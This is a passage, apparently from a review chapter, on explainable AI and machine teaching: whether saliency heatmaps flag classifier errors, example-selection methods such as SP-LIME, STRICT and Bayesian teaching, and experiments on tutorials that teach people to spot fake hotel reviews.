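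The marked region may also have little to do with the decision. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) warns that a heatmap can mark a tumour while the classifier relies on something elsewhere in the image. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heatmaps rarely separate what caused a prediction from things that merely occur alongside the disease, such as surgical staples or pen marks. One surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that a heatmap did not show how confident the AI was.

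Some hospitals might hope to use heatmaps as an automatic warning, assuming that a prediction is probably wrong if its heatmap marks the wrong part of the body. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two models on more than 25,000 chest X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. For each of about 300,000 decisions per model, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They compared this with the model's margin, or how far its score was from the cut-off for reporting a disease.

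In the Vietnamese hospitals, 56.6 percent of the diseases that one model reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half of its reports with the largest margins reduced that share to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3 percent. At the American hospital where the model was trained, the heatmap rule slightly increased the share of false alarms. Adding the heatmap measure never meaningfully improved a warning system based on confidence. Both models passed the randomisation test, so a heatmap can depend on what a model has learned and still be little help in spotting its mistakes.

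If a network's last step averages over the image, a Grad-CAM heatmap only spreads the model's score across the picture, so it cannot be independent evidence that the score is right. A radiologist can add knowledge that the score does not contain, but Chapagai and colleagues measured only where the colour fell and did not test how radiologists use the heatmaps.

A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this directly. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their faulty models relied on the planted cues by adding each cue to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with that cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 percent of the time and normal if it happened less than 10 percent. The test also works for a blurred background, which the heatmaps did not reveal, but only if the reviewer thinks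 to test for blur.

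## Choosing and ordering worked examples

The highlights in a review explain one prediction, so a person who wants to learn a model's general patterns has to study several reviews. Lai and colleagues had 1,280 hotel reviews available for their tutorial, but they used only ten to keep a session to about half an hour. There are about $3 \times 10^{24}$ ways to choose ten reviews from 1,280, and 3.6 million orders to show them in. A random choice may include several reviews that show the same pattern and none that show another important one.

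### Teaching a threshold with two examples

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the answer can choose examples from which a learner will infer it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) starts with a simple case. A classifier might, for example, give each review a score between 0 and 1 and label it fake if the score reaches a threshold. The learner sees scores and labels, and has to work out the threshold.

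If the reviews are random, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between the highest score labelled genuine and the lowest score labelled fake. After $n$ reviews this gap is about $1/n$, so the learner needs about 1,000 reviews to locate the threshold to within 0.001. In active learning, the learner chooses which scores to ask about and needs about ten, because each answer halves the range. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs two reviews, a genuine one that scores 0.2995 and a fake one that scores 0.3005.

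More generally, the teacher looks for the set of examples $D$ that minimises

$$\text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{Cost}(D), \qquad \text{where } \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is what the learner infers from the examples, and the risk measures how far $\hat\theta$ is from what the teacher wanted. The cost can be the number of examples or the effort of studying them, and $\eta$ is the weight given to the cost.

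To solve this, the teacher has to know $\text{Learn}$, the function that describes how the learner gets from examples to a conclusion. The two reviews on either side of 0.3 work only for a learner who can see the scores and knows that the label changes once. Someone who saw two nearly identical reviews with opposite labels and no scores would probably be confused.

Zhu and colleagues use a problem about slopes to show how much the choice of examples depends on the learner. To teach $y = x$ to a learner that draws a line from the origin through the data, a teacher needs only the point (1, 1). A more cautious learner might pull its estimate towards zero, inferring a slope of $xy/(x^2 + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures its caution. With $\lambda = 1$, this learner would infer a slope of 0.5 from (1, 1). The teacher could compensate by showing the false point (1, 2), which gives a slope of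 1, but a learner with $\lambda = 2$ would infer 0.67 from the same point.

A teacher who uses only true examples can do better with a more extreme one. The point (10, 10) gives the learner a slope of 0.99 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.98 if $\lambda = 2$. A clear example can therefore partly make up for not knowing the learner well. This matters for tutorials, because everyone usually studies the same examples. Zhu and colleagues note that no single set will generally teach every student perfectly, so a designer has to choose between doing best for the average student and doing best for the worst one.

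Learners can also make wrong assumptions about the teacher. If six examples out of ten mention Chicago, a reader might conclude that the designer considers the word important, or that most reviews contain it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people teach image models, warns that teaching can lose its benefit when it differs from what the learner expects.

### Covering the words that matter to a model

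Ribeiro and colleagues introduced SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which doesn't rely on a theory of how people learn. It uses only the explanations of the model's predictions and a fixed number, $B$, of explanations that a reader is assumed to have the patience to read. It looks for the $B$ examples that together show as many of the important words as possible.

The method starts by running LIME, which estimates how much each word affected a prediction, on every review. It puts the results in a matrix $W$ with a row for each review and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of review $i$, without its sign, or zero if the explanation leaves the word out. The global importance of a word is the square root of its column's sum:

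$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

Because of the square root, a word with four times the total weight of another is only twice as important. The coverage of a set of reviews $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,]\; I_j$$

Suppose there are four reviews and five words, and the reader has time for two reviews. The weights are made up:

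| | Chicago | bathroom | husband | small | vacation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Review 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

SP-LIME picks reviews greedily, always adding the one that raises coverage most. It starts with Review 1, which covers "Chicago" and "bathroom" for a coverage of $3 + 3 = 6$. Review 2 would give 5, and Reviews 3 and 4 would give 4 each. Once "Chicago" and "bathroom" are covered, they add nothing more, so Review 2 would add 2 for "husband", and Reviews 3 and 4 would add 1 each. SP-LIME picks Review 2 and finishes with a coverage of 8.

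Reviews 2 and 3 are a better pair, since together they cover four words and score 9, but the greedy method had already chosen Review 1. A computer can check all six pairs when there are only four reviews, but it cannot check every set when there are 1,280 reviews and a budget of ten. The general problem is NP-hard, so an exact search can take impractically long.

The greedy method still comes with a guarantee, because coverage has diminishing returns. Review 2 adds 5 to an empty set but only 2 once Review 1 is there, and no review can ever add more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Mathematicians call this property submodularity:

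$$c(A \cup \{x\}) - c(A) \;\ge\; c(A' \cup \{x\}) - c(A') \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq A'$$

The greedy method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the coverage of the best possible set of $B$ reviews. The gap is the difference in coverage between the best set and the current one. Adding all $B$ reviews from the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close $1/B$ of it or more if added now. The greedy choice adds at least as much coverage as that review, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/B$ of the gap. After $B$ steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/B)^B$ of the best coverage. This is 25 percent for two reviews and 35 percent for ten, and it approaches $1/e$, or 37 percent, as $B$ grows. In the example, the greedy method reached 89 percent of the best coverage.

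The guarantee applies only to coverage, and better coverage may not mean that people learn more. Review 4 counts as fully covering "Chicago" even though the word had little weight in that review. Because SP-LIME ignores whether a word's weight is positive or negative, it could also fill a tutorial entirely with fake reviews.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers. The classifiers were about equally accurate on the available data, but one did worse on new data, where some planted misleading words no longer predicted the answer. The simulated users were programmed to distrust any planted word in the explanations they were shown. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to better choices than randomly picked explanations, especially when users saw only a few. It also helped real people choose between classifiers. The method may be particularly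 suited to finding faults, because a reviewer might need to see a bad word only once to reject it, whereas someone who wants to use a word as evidence later has to remember it.

### Repeating words at a distance

Lai and colleagues adapted SP-LIME for tutorials by drawing on research into spaced repetition, which finds that people remember material better when they meet it again after a gap. In their version, a word counts only if it appears in two examples that are at least three positions apart:

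$$\sum_j \mathbb{1}[\,\text{last}_j - \text{first}_j \ge 3\,]\; I_j$$

Here $\text{first}_j$ and $\text{last}_j$ are the positions of the first and last examples whose highlights include word $j$. "Chicago" counts if it is highlighted in the first and fourth examples, but not if it is highlighted only in the first and third. The score now depends on which examples the tutorial contains and on their order.

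Each review has ten highlighted words, so ten reviews can show up to 100 different words. The new rule counts only words that appear at least twice, so at most 50 can count. The designer covers fewer words in the hope that readers will remember more.

This change also breaks submodularity, the property that the greedy guarantee relies on. Suppose a tutorial has no review that mentions Chicago, and the designer puts Review 4 in fourth place. "Chicago" now appears only once, so it adds nothing to the score. If Review 1, which also mentions Chicago, is already in first place, the same addition makes "Chicago" count and raises the score by 3. Under submodularity, a review can't add more to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains.

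A greedy algorithm that fills the positions in order would have no basis for its first three choices, since every sequence of three or fewer reviews scores zero. The argument that each step closes a share of the gap to the best tutorial's score also fails, because a review from that tutorial may add nothing until the review it depends on is in place. A designer could instead start with ten random reviews and keep any swap that raises the score, but the 63 percent guarantee would not apply.

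The research behind spaced repetition also concerns longer gaps than a tutorial allows. Zhu and colleagues describe flashcard programs that decide when to repeat a word by modeling how a person's chance of recalling it decays over time. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) models crowd workers whose memory of earlier examples fades exponentially. In the hotel-review tutorial, a gap of three positions could last less than a couple of minutes. Neither SP-LIME nor spaced repetition made people significantly more accurate than ten random reviews did.

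### Learners who hold on to wrong rules

SP-LIME and its spaced version don't account for what readers already believe. One participant in the hotel-review interviews judged reviews by their length, assuming that no real guest would spend time writing a long one. A good teacher who knew this would show that person a long genuine review.

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, built a method called STRICT around such beliefs. They assume that a learner starts with some rule, such as "bright wings mean a butterfly", and keeps it until an example contradicts it. The learner then switches at random to another rule, and is less likely to pick one that has done badly on the examples so far. After a set of examples $A$, the probability that the learner holds rule $h$ is

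$$P(h \mid A) \propto P_0(h) \prod_{x \in A:\; h \text{ is wrong on } x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha |h(x)|}}$$

where $P_0(h)$ is the probability that the learner starts with the rule, $|h(x)|$ is how confidently the rule classifies image $x$, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the learner reacts to a contradiction. With $\alpha = 2$, the value that the researchers used, a confident mistake ($|h(x)| = 1$) multiplies a rule's weight by 0.12. A borderline mistake ($|h(x)| = 0.1$) multiplies it by 0.45, so it hardly separates the rule from one that got the image right.

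At each step, STRICT adds the image that removes the most weight from inaccurate rules, with more credit for removing weight from the least accurate ones. The researchers chose a version of this score with diminishing returns, which let them prove that, under their assumptions about the learner, STRICT needs close to the fewest examples possible.

The method also produces a sensible order without a separate ordering rule. It starts with easy images, which bad rules misclassify by a wide margin, and moves on to harder ones. A teacher who assumes a perfect learner (the limit as $\alpha$ grows) does the opposite. One contradiction eliminates a rule for such a learner, however borderline the image, so images near the boundary, like the two reviews on either side of 0.3, are efficient examples.

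To use STRICT, designers need a list of rules that people might hold. For a task on butterflies and moths, Singla and colleagues asked 60 online workers to label 160 photographs and inferred the rule that best described each worker's answers. For a task on an endangered woodpecker, they described the birds by 13 features, such as a red crown, and listed 339 simple rules that each combined a few of these features. A third task used artificial insects so that nobody could have prior knowledge of them.

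They then taught other workers. Each worker guessed the label of each teaching image, saw the right answer, and afterwards classified 10 or 16 new images without feedback. 780 workers learned the insects, 300 the butterflies and 520 the woodpeckers. The comparison groups saw random images, images chosen for a perfect learner, or no teaching images at all.

Workers taught by STRICT did significantly better than untaught workers on all three tasks. They also made fewer mistakes than workers who saw random images, though the evidence for this is weaker. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, was 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The advantage over teaching that assumes a perfect learner was clearer on the woodpeckers, with a p-value of 0.002. Choosing examples based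 on wrong assumptions about the learner may therefore waste much of the effort.

### Adding heatmaps to the examples

In these experiments, workers learned that an image showed a moth but had to work out which part mattered. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, added a heatmap for the correct label to each teaching image. Their method, EXPLAIN, extends STRICT by giving priority to images whose heatmaps mark a small, distinct region, because these should be easier to understand. It also gives priority to images that resemble others of the same class, because STRICT tended to choose unusual ones.

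The researchers recruited about 40 online workers for each combination of task and teaching method. Each worker studied 20 images and then classified 20 new ones without heatmaps or feedback. The three tasks were to distinguish five butterfly species, three conditions visible in retinal scans, and three handwritten Chinese characters.

| Accuracy on new images | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
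|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retina scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Heatmaps raised accuracy by more than 11 points on two tasks, even when the training images were chosen at random. This is a larger gain than most studies have found when people see heatmaps while they decide. During training, a heatmap of the correct label can direct a novice to the right part of a retina scan, while a heatmap of a model's prediction may only make a wrong answer look convincing. The two-point gain on the butterfly task could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

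Choosing the images as well raised accuracy by another ten points on the retina scans but lowered it by more than 12 points on the Chinese characters. The fourth image that EXPLAIN chose showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners got it wrong. Every learner in the group saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected them all. With random selection, each learner gets a different sequence, so an unlucky choice harms only some of them.

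The researchers suspected that the neural network used in the method was a poor measure of which characters look alike. They asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance and rebuilt the learner model from their answers. They also rated by hand how easy the heatmaps were to understand. Accuracy with EXPLAIN rose to 65.4 percent, above every other method on that task. The researchers made these changes after seeing the first result, and because they made both at once, we can't tell which one helped. But the improvement suggests that designers should try a fixed sequence on a few people before they use it for everyone.

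### Bayesian teaching

The image-teaching experiments tested whether people learned the true categories. A reviewer may instead need to predict what a model will do, including when it is wrong. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, chose examples for this purpose. In Bayesian teaching, the teacher simulates a learner and favours the examples that make it most likely to reach the intended conclusion:

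$$P(\text{examples} \mid y^*, x^*) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(y^* \mid x^*, \text{examples})$$

Here $x^*$ is an image and $y^*$ is the label that the model gives it. If the model mistakes a barn for a flagpole, the teacher looks for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the simulated learner to label the image "flagpole" too. The simulated learner was a neural network with nearly the same structure as the model.

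The experiment had 631 participants in 15 conditions. They saw an image and two possible labels, and predicted which label the model would choose. Some saw helpful examples, some saw random ones, and some saw none. The conditions also differed in whether people saw heatmaps and whether the categories had real names. The experiment included twice as many wrong model predictions as correct ones.

| Share of the model's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Helpful examples and heatmaps |
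|---|---|---|
| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Images the model got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Images the model got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the model would give the same answer they would. The explanations made them expect more mistakes, which made their predictions more accurate overall because mistakes were common in the test. With a model that is right nine times in ten, the same changes would lower the accuracy of people's predictions from about 80 to 75 percent.

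When the model was right, people predicted its answers better with helpful examples than with random ones, but when it was wrong, the difference was not significant. Heatmaps helped people predict the model's mistakes but made them somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. The overall gain on mistakes therefore seems to come mainly from the heatmaps. The researchers drew the "random" examples evenly across the whole range of helpfulness, including sets that misled the simulated learner, so they were not an ordinary random sample. Across all conditions, having examples did not significantly improve people's predictions. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the model classified correctly, such as similar breeds of dog.

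These examples were real-time assistance, because Yang and colleagues chose a new set for every image. A tutorial needs one set that works for many later cases. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier use of Bayesian teaching that comes closer to this. It used three training images per category to represent what a classifier had learned about that category.

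People who can predict a model's output may still not know whether to follow it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) choose examples by comparing the model's errors with the person's own. The ten hotel reviews could not have taught people where the model fails, because it happened to classify all of them correctly.

### Simple examples and human teachers

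Newer work gives stronger evidence that selecting examples can help, though in an artificial task. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked people to infer three short patterns of beads from a single necklace of ten beads in two colours. If 0 and 1 stand for the colours, the patterns 000, 11 and 001 all occur in both 0000000111 and 0001100011. But 13 wrong sets of patterns also fit the first necklace, and 46 fit the second, so a Bayesian teacher prefers the first.

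In an experiment with 295 learners, those who saw necklaces from the Bayesian teacher recovered the patterns better than those who saw random necklaces containing the same patterns. Simpler necklaces led to better learning regardless of their source. This is a problem for SP-LIME, which favours reviews with many important words because they cover more. A review with ten highlighted words gives the reader many possible explanations for its label.

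Learners did best with necklaces made by other people. Ham and colleagues offered the 151 human teachers a bonus that depended on how well their learners did. The Bayesian model fitted the teachers' choices better once it included a tendency to lay out the patterns from left to right, which probably matches how learners read a necklace. Designers might get similar help by asking experienced moderators to choose examples from an algorithm's shortlist.

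People also change their choices with the number of examples. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed 24 adults a range of cartoon creatures that gradually changed from one form to another, and asked which they would use to teach someone the species. With one example to give, people most often chose the creature in the middle. With two, the most popular choice was one from each end, and with three, both ends and the middle. The best match to their choices came from methods that seek a set $S$ in which every case has a close representative:

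$$\max_{S} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

This formula covers cases, whereas SP-LIME covers words. It also has diminishing returns, so the guarantee for greedy selection still applies. Qiu and colleagues studied only what people choose, and a set chosen this way might not teach better than a random one.

The information shown with worked examples can affect how well people judge new cases, even when the examples stay the same. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which everyone studied the same cases about blood alcohol levels and then judged new ones. People who had also seen what change would have flipped each answer were right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for people who had seen which feature mattered and 59.0 percent for a control group.

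*Beyond Proxy Metrics* also tested 14 AI models that handle both text and images as stand-ins for the human learners. For eight of the models, the three kinds of teaching ranked in the same order as they did for people. A random ranking would match one time in six, so the agreement is encouraging, although similar models may share the same tendencies. If such models could also predict which examples people learn from, designers could use them to compare thousands of tutorials and then test only the best few on people.

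## Tutorials that teach the patterns a model has found

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether a tutorial built from a model helps people spot fake hotel reviews. Each experiment had 480 online workers, 80 per condition, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. They trained their models on 80 percent of the 1,600 reviews and kept the other 320 to test both the models and the workers.

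Most of the tutorials came from the word-weight model. The third experiment also used BERT, a neural network from 2018 that represents each word based on the words around it. BERT was right on 90.9 percent of the test reviews, compared with 86.3 percent for the word-weight model.

### What a participant saw

Workers first read about the task and answered a few questions about it. Anyone who failed could not continue. The researchers added some of the questions after participants in a trial thought a computer had written the fake reviews. Another question checked that workers could tell red from green by having them name the colour of a word.

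One example in the tutorial was the enthusiastic review of a stay in Chicago. After the worker guessed, the screen showed the answers and the words that supported each possible label.

The tutorial didn't show workers the researchers' explanation for why "chicago" pointed to a fake review, which was that real guests name specific places instead. All the reviews were of Chicago hotels, so a worker could reasonably have expected real guests to mention the city at least as often as people who had never been there. The word "on" was just as puzzling without the guidelines, which list it among words that describe location.

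After the tutorial, each worker judged 20 test reviews. They earned $2.50 plus five cents for each correct answer.

### Deciding without help

In the first experiment, workers had no help while they judged the reviews. One group had no tutorial. The others had the guidelines, ten random examples, ten examples chosen by SP-LIME, ten chosen for spaced repetition, or the guidelines and the spaced repetition examples together. Lai and colleagues predicted that every tutorial would help, that examples would work better than guidelines, that carefully selected examples would work better than random ones, and that the combination would work best.

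After any of the tutorials, people got about 12 of 20 reviews right (60 percent), while the model would get about 17. All five groups with a tutorial did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007), not for the combination (p = 0.10) or the other tutorials. People who saw carefully selected examples did no better than those who saw random ones. The choice of tutorial, including none, accounted for just 3.3 percent of the variation in people's scores.

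The experiment could easily have missed small differences between tutorials. If every judgement has a 60 percent chance of being right, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the average score of 80 people has a standard error of 1.2 points. With six groups to compare, the difference between two of them must be about five points to be significant. An improvement of two or three points from better examples could therefore go undetected.

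Workers liked the tutorials more than their accuracy would suggest. Of the 400 workers who had a tutorial, 73.8 percent called it useful. This rose to about 90 percent for the combination, although it had not significantly improved accuracy. The random examples had significantly improved accuracy, but workers were significantly less likely to call them useful.

### Words without reasons

Before the experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students take a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews while thinking aloud. Each student took one of four tutorials, with four students per tutorial. All eight who had the guidelines remembered and used a couple of them.

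Of the 12 participants who studied selected examples, seven mostly memorised words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why particular words suggested that a review was genuine or fake, and they invented reasons to help them remember. A few worked out something close to the guidelines on their own. For example, one student called a review fake because it offered nothing specific.

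Memorised words are a weak substitute for the model, which adds up the weights of every word in a review. A student who remembers three words can use them only when they appear. Most reviews also contain words of both kinds, as the Chicago example does, and a student who has memorised the colours but not the weights cannot tell which kind has more total weight. A student who knows that fakes tend to lack concrete detail can apply this to a review that contains none of the memorised words.

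Sixteen students are too few to prove that the gains were small because the tutorials lacked reasons, and the experiments did not compare tutorials with and without reasons. But the online workers made similar complaints. Lai and colleagues concluded that tutorials should explain why a word matters. They thought such explanations would be hard to generate automatically, and suggested asking people to propose theories and test them on the model.

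### Highlights after a tutorial

People might also have understood the patterns but forgotten them. In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and the researchers varied the help on screen during the 20 test reviews.

| Help during the test | Result |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% correct |
| Unsigned highlights | No significant gain |
| Signed highlights | About 70% correct |
| Signed highlights and the model's answer | No significant further gain |
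| The same, with guidelines to consult | No significant further gain |
| The same, with a statement that the model is about 86% accurate | No significant further gain |

People did better because the words were coloured red and green, so they no longer had to remember which answer each word supported. They could also guess the model's answer from the balance of colours, which may be why showing them the answer helped so little. Even the people who could see the answer scored well below the 86 percent they would have got by copying it.

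Of the 320 people who saw signed highlights, 26 did better than the model on their 20 reviews, compared with two of the 480 in the first experiment. Some of the 26 were probably lucky, since 20 reviews is a short test.

Every group in the second experiment took the tutorial, so the experiment cannot isolate the tutorial's effect. Lai and Tan's 2019 participants had reached 74.6 percent without a tutorial when they could see the model's answer and its accuracy. The best result with the tutorial was not noticeably higher. Lai and colleagues argue that the tutorial mainly let people do about as well with signed highlights alone, which left the decisions more their own. But the 2019 highlights were unsigned, so the improvement could have come from the colours instead of the tutorial.

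### The simpler model taught people better

The third experiment separated the two. Half the workers took a tutorial of ten examples, and everyone saw highlights during the test. The highlights came from the word-weight model, from BERT's attention weights or from LIME applied to BERT. Nobody saw a model's answers, so people could not benefit from BERT's higher accuracy by copying them.

Workers who took the tutorial scored higher with all three kinds of highlight. The tutorial's overall effect was highly statistically significant but accounted for only 4.9 percent of the variation in scores, while the kind of highlight accounted for 13 percent. Workers scored highest with the word-weight model, followed by LIME and then attention. With the word-weight model and a tutorial, they again scored about 70 percent.

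Attention was at a disadvantage because its highlights are unsigned. LIME's are signed, which makes it a fairer comparison, but people still learned more from the less accurate word-weight model. A likely reason is that this model gives "chicago" the same colour in every review, so ten examples are a good guide to the next one. Earlier work by the same group found that the words that matter most to deep models vary more from one review to the next.

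However, LIME only approximates BERT, while the word weights are exactly what the simpler model uses. The experiment therefore cannot show whether BERT is hard to learn from or LIME describes it badly. The result gives designers who want people to make better decisions on their own a reason to train a simple model just for teaching. That would not help a reviewer who has to predict what BERT will do.

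### Letting people experiment with the model

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) followed up the idea of letting people test their own theories. They ran three tasks, each with 1,296 online workers. In the first, workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

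The tutorials had five or six examples chosen by SP-LIME. After each example, workers took a quiz in which they named one feature that pointed toward each possible answer. In the interactive version, they could also change a defendant's age or offence with a slider or menu, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the model's answer changed. Some groups had help only during the tutorial, and others also had it during the test. An untrained group saw two plain examples.

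The researchers also made half of the test cases unlike the ones the models had learned from. They trained the models only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older, or on biographies of at least 281 characters, and included younger defendants and shorter biographies in the test. People who understand a pattern should more easily notice where it stops applying, such as when "Chicago" appears in a review of a New York hotel.

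| Accuracy | People alone, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On the unfamiliar cases, the models lost much of their advantage over people, mostly because the models did worse. In the two tasks about defendants, no combination of tutorial and help made a significant difference on either kind of case. In the biography task, people did better with help on the screen, but interactive help was no better than ordinary highlights with the model's answer. No group of people significantly outperformed the model in any task, even on unfamiliar cases.

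Workers who had interactive help also spent longer on the session, about 12 minutes compared with seven for the others. In both tasks about defendants, they were more likely to call the on-screen help useful.

The tools may have encouraged some bad habits. In the reoffending task, people who had used the tools were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their decisions. Race did correlate with reoffending in the data, so it had some predictive value, but the researchers say a deployed model should not use it. In the pretrial task, people who had used the tools were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name earlier convictions, which were a better guide.

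A pilot study with 15 students suggests why experimenting helped so little. The pretrial model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would follow the terms of release. One student expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because the consequences are worse. A student who switched the charge from "drug" to "violent" would see the model's answer change, which would confirm the pattern but not explain it. Another student knew how the tools worked but not what to do with them.

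Other students fixed on one or two patterns and applied them too widely. Something similar may have happened in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), where people who had learned when a language model tends to fail became worse at predicting its failures in four subjects.

### Answering the mistake a person is likely to make

An explanation can give a reason without addressing what confuses the reader. Someone who wonders why "Chicago" suggests a fake review probably expects real guests to mention the city, and an explanation that doesn't address this expectation may not change their mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built explanations around the answer a person would probably have given.

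Participants in the study chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One person, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and the group setting. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

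To produce this, the researchers trained two models of the same form, one on the choices of an exercise specialist and one on those of online workers. The second predicts the likely human choice. The software then compares the two exercises using the specialist's weights:

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{human}})$$

Here $g(x, y)$ is a list of scores for how well exercise $y$ suits person $x$ in each respect, $w$ is a list of weights, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose pilates scores 1 for muscle, 2 for flexibility and 1 for Natalie's preferences, while resistance training scores 2, 0 and 1. The differences are −1, 2 and 0. The explanation gives muscle as a reason for resistance training and flexibility as a reason for pilates, and leaves out her preferences because both exercises suit them equally. GPT-4 turned the result into sentences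 and added background facts, such as why pilates improves flexibility.

The main analysis covered 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, 14 with one of five kinds of help, and then five more alone. The scores below are for the last five, adjusted for how people did on the first five.

| Help on the 14 questions | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
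| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown afterwards | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who had ordinary explanations or no help. Ordinary explanations did not lead to significantly more learning than no help. The difference between the contrast with the predicted answer and the contrast with a random exercise was not significant (p = 0.09). A random exercise from a list of seven usually suits the person in some way, so it may also have been a reasonable comparison.

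The gain over ordinary explanations was 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The researchers tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the gain lasts. People who like to weigh other viewpoints benefited more from the contrast with the predicted answer, scoring 52 percent compared with 42 percent for the rest. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

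Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the simulated AI was wrong, participants followed it in 58 percent of their answers with either kind of explanation. This may be partly because, on those questions, the AI recommended the most popular wrong exercise and the explanation compared it with the second most popular wrong one, so the comparison never pointed to the right answer. Over-reliance has also been hard to reduce by other means. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions improved people's reliance on AI in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

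Participants learned while they were deciding, but a tutorial could use the same method. In the hotel-review tutorial, the text beside "chicago" might acknowledge that people could expect real guests to name the city, then point out that real guests have more specific places to mention. To write such text, someone first has to know the reason for the pattern. A specialist could supply it in the exercise task, but when a model has discovered a pattern that no specialist knew about, researchers may have only a guess.

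### Lessons written by language models

Language models can now propose patterns in plain sentences. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, applied this to the same hotel reviews. They gave a language model some labelled reviews and summaries of papers on deception, and asked it to write down patterns that might separate genuine reviews from fakes. The model then used each pattern to classify more reviews, and the software scored the pattern by

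$$\text{accuracy} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of reviews processed so far, $n$ is the number on which the software has tried this pattern, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for patterns with few trials. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 100. A pattern that was right on 70 percent of 80 reviews scores 0.82, while one that was right on 60 percent of ten scores 0.94. The second gets another trial because its low accuracy may just be bad luck. When the best patterns fail on enough reviews, the language model studies those reviews and writes new patterns.

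The patterns also helped with hotel reviews from cities other than Chicago and from other websites. On these reviews, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got 55.5 percent right without any patterns, 59.2 percent with patterns drawn only from papers, 75.2 percent with patterns drawn only from reviews, and 77.8 percent with patterns that combined both sources.

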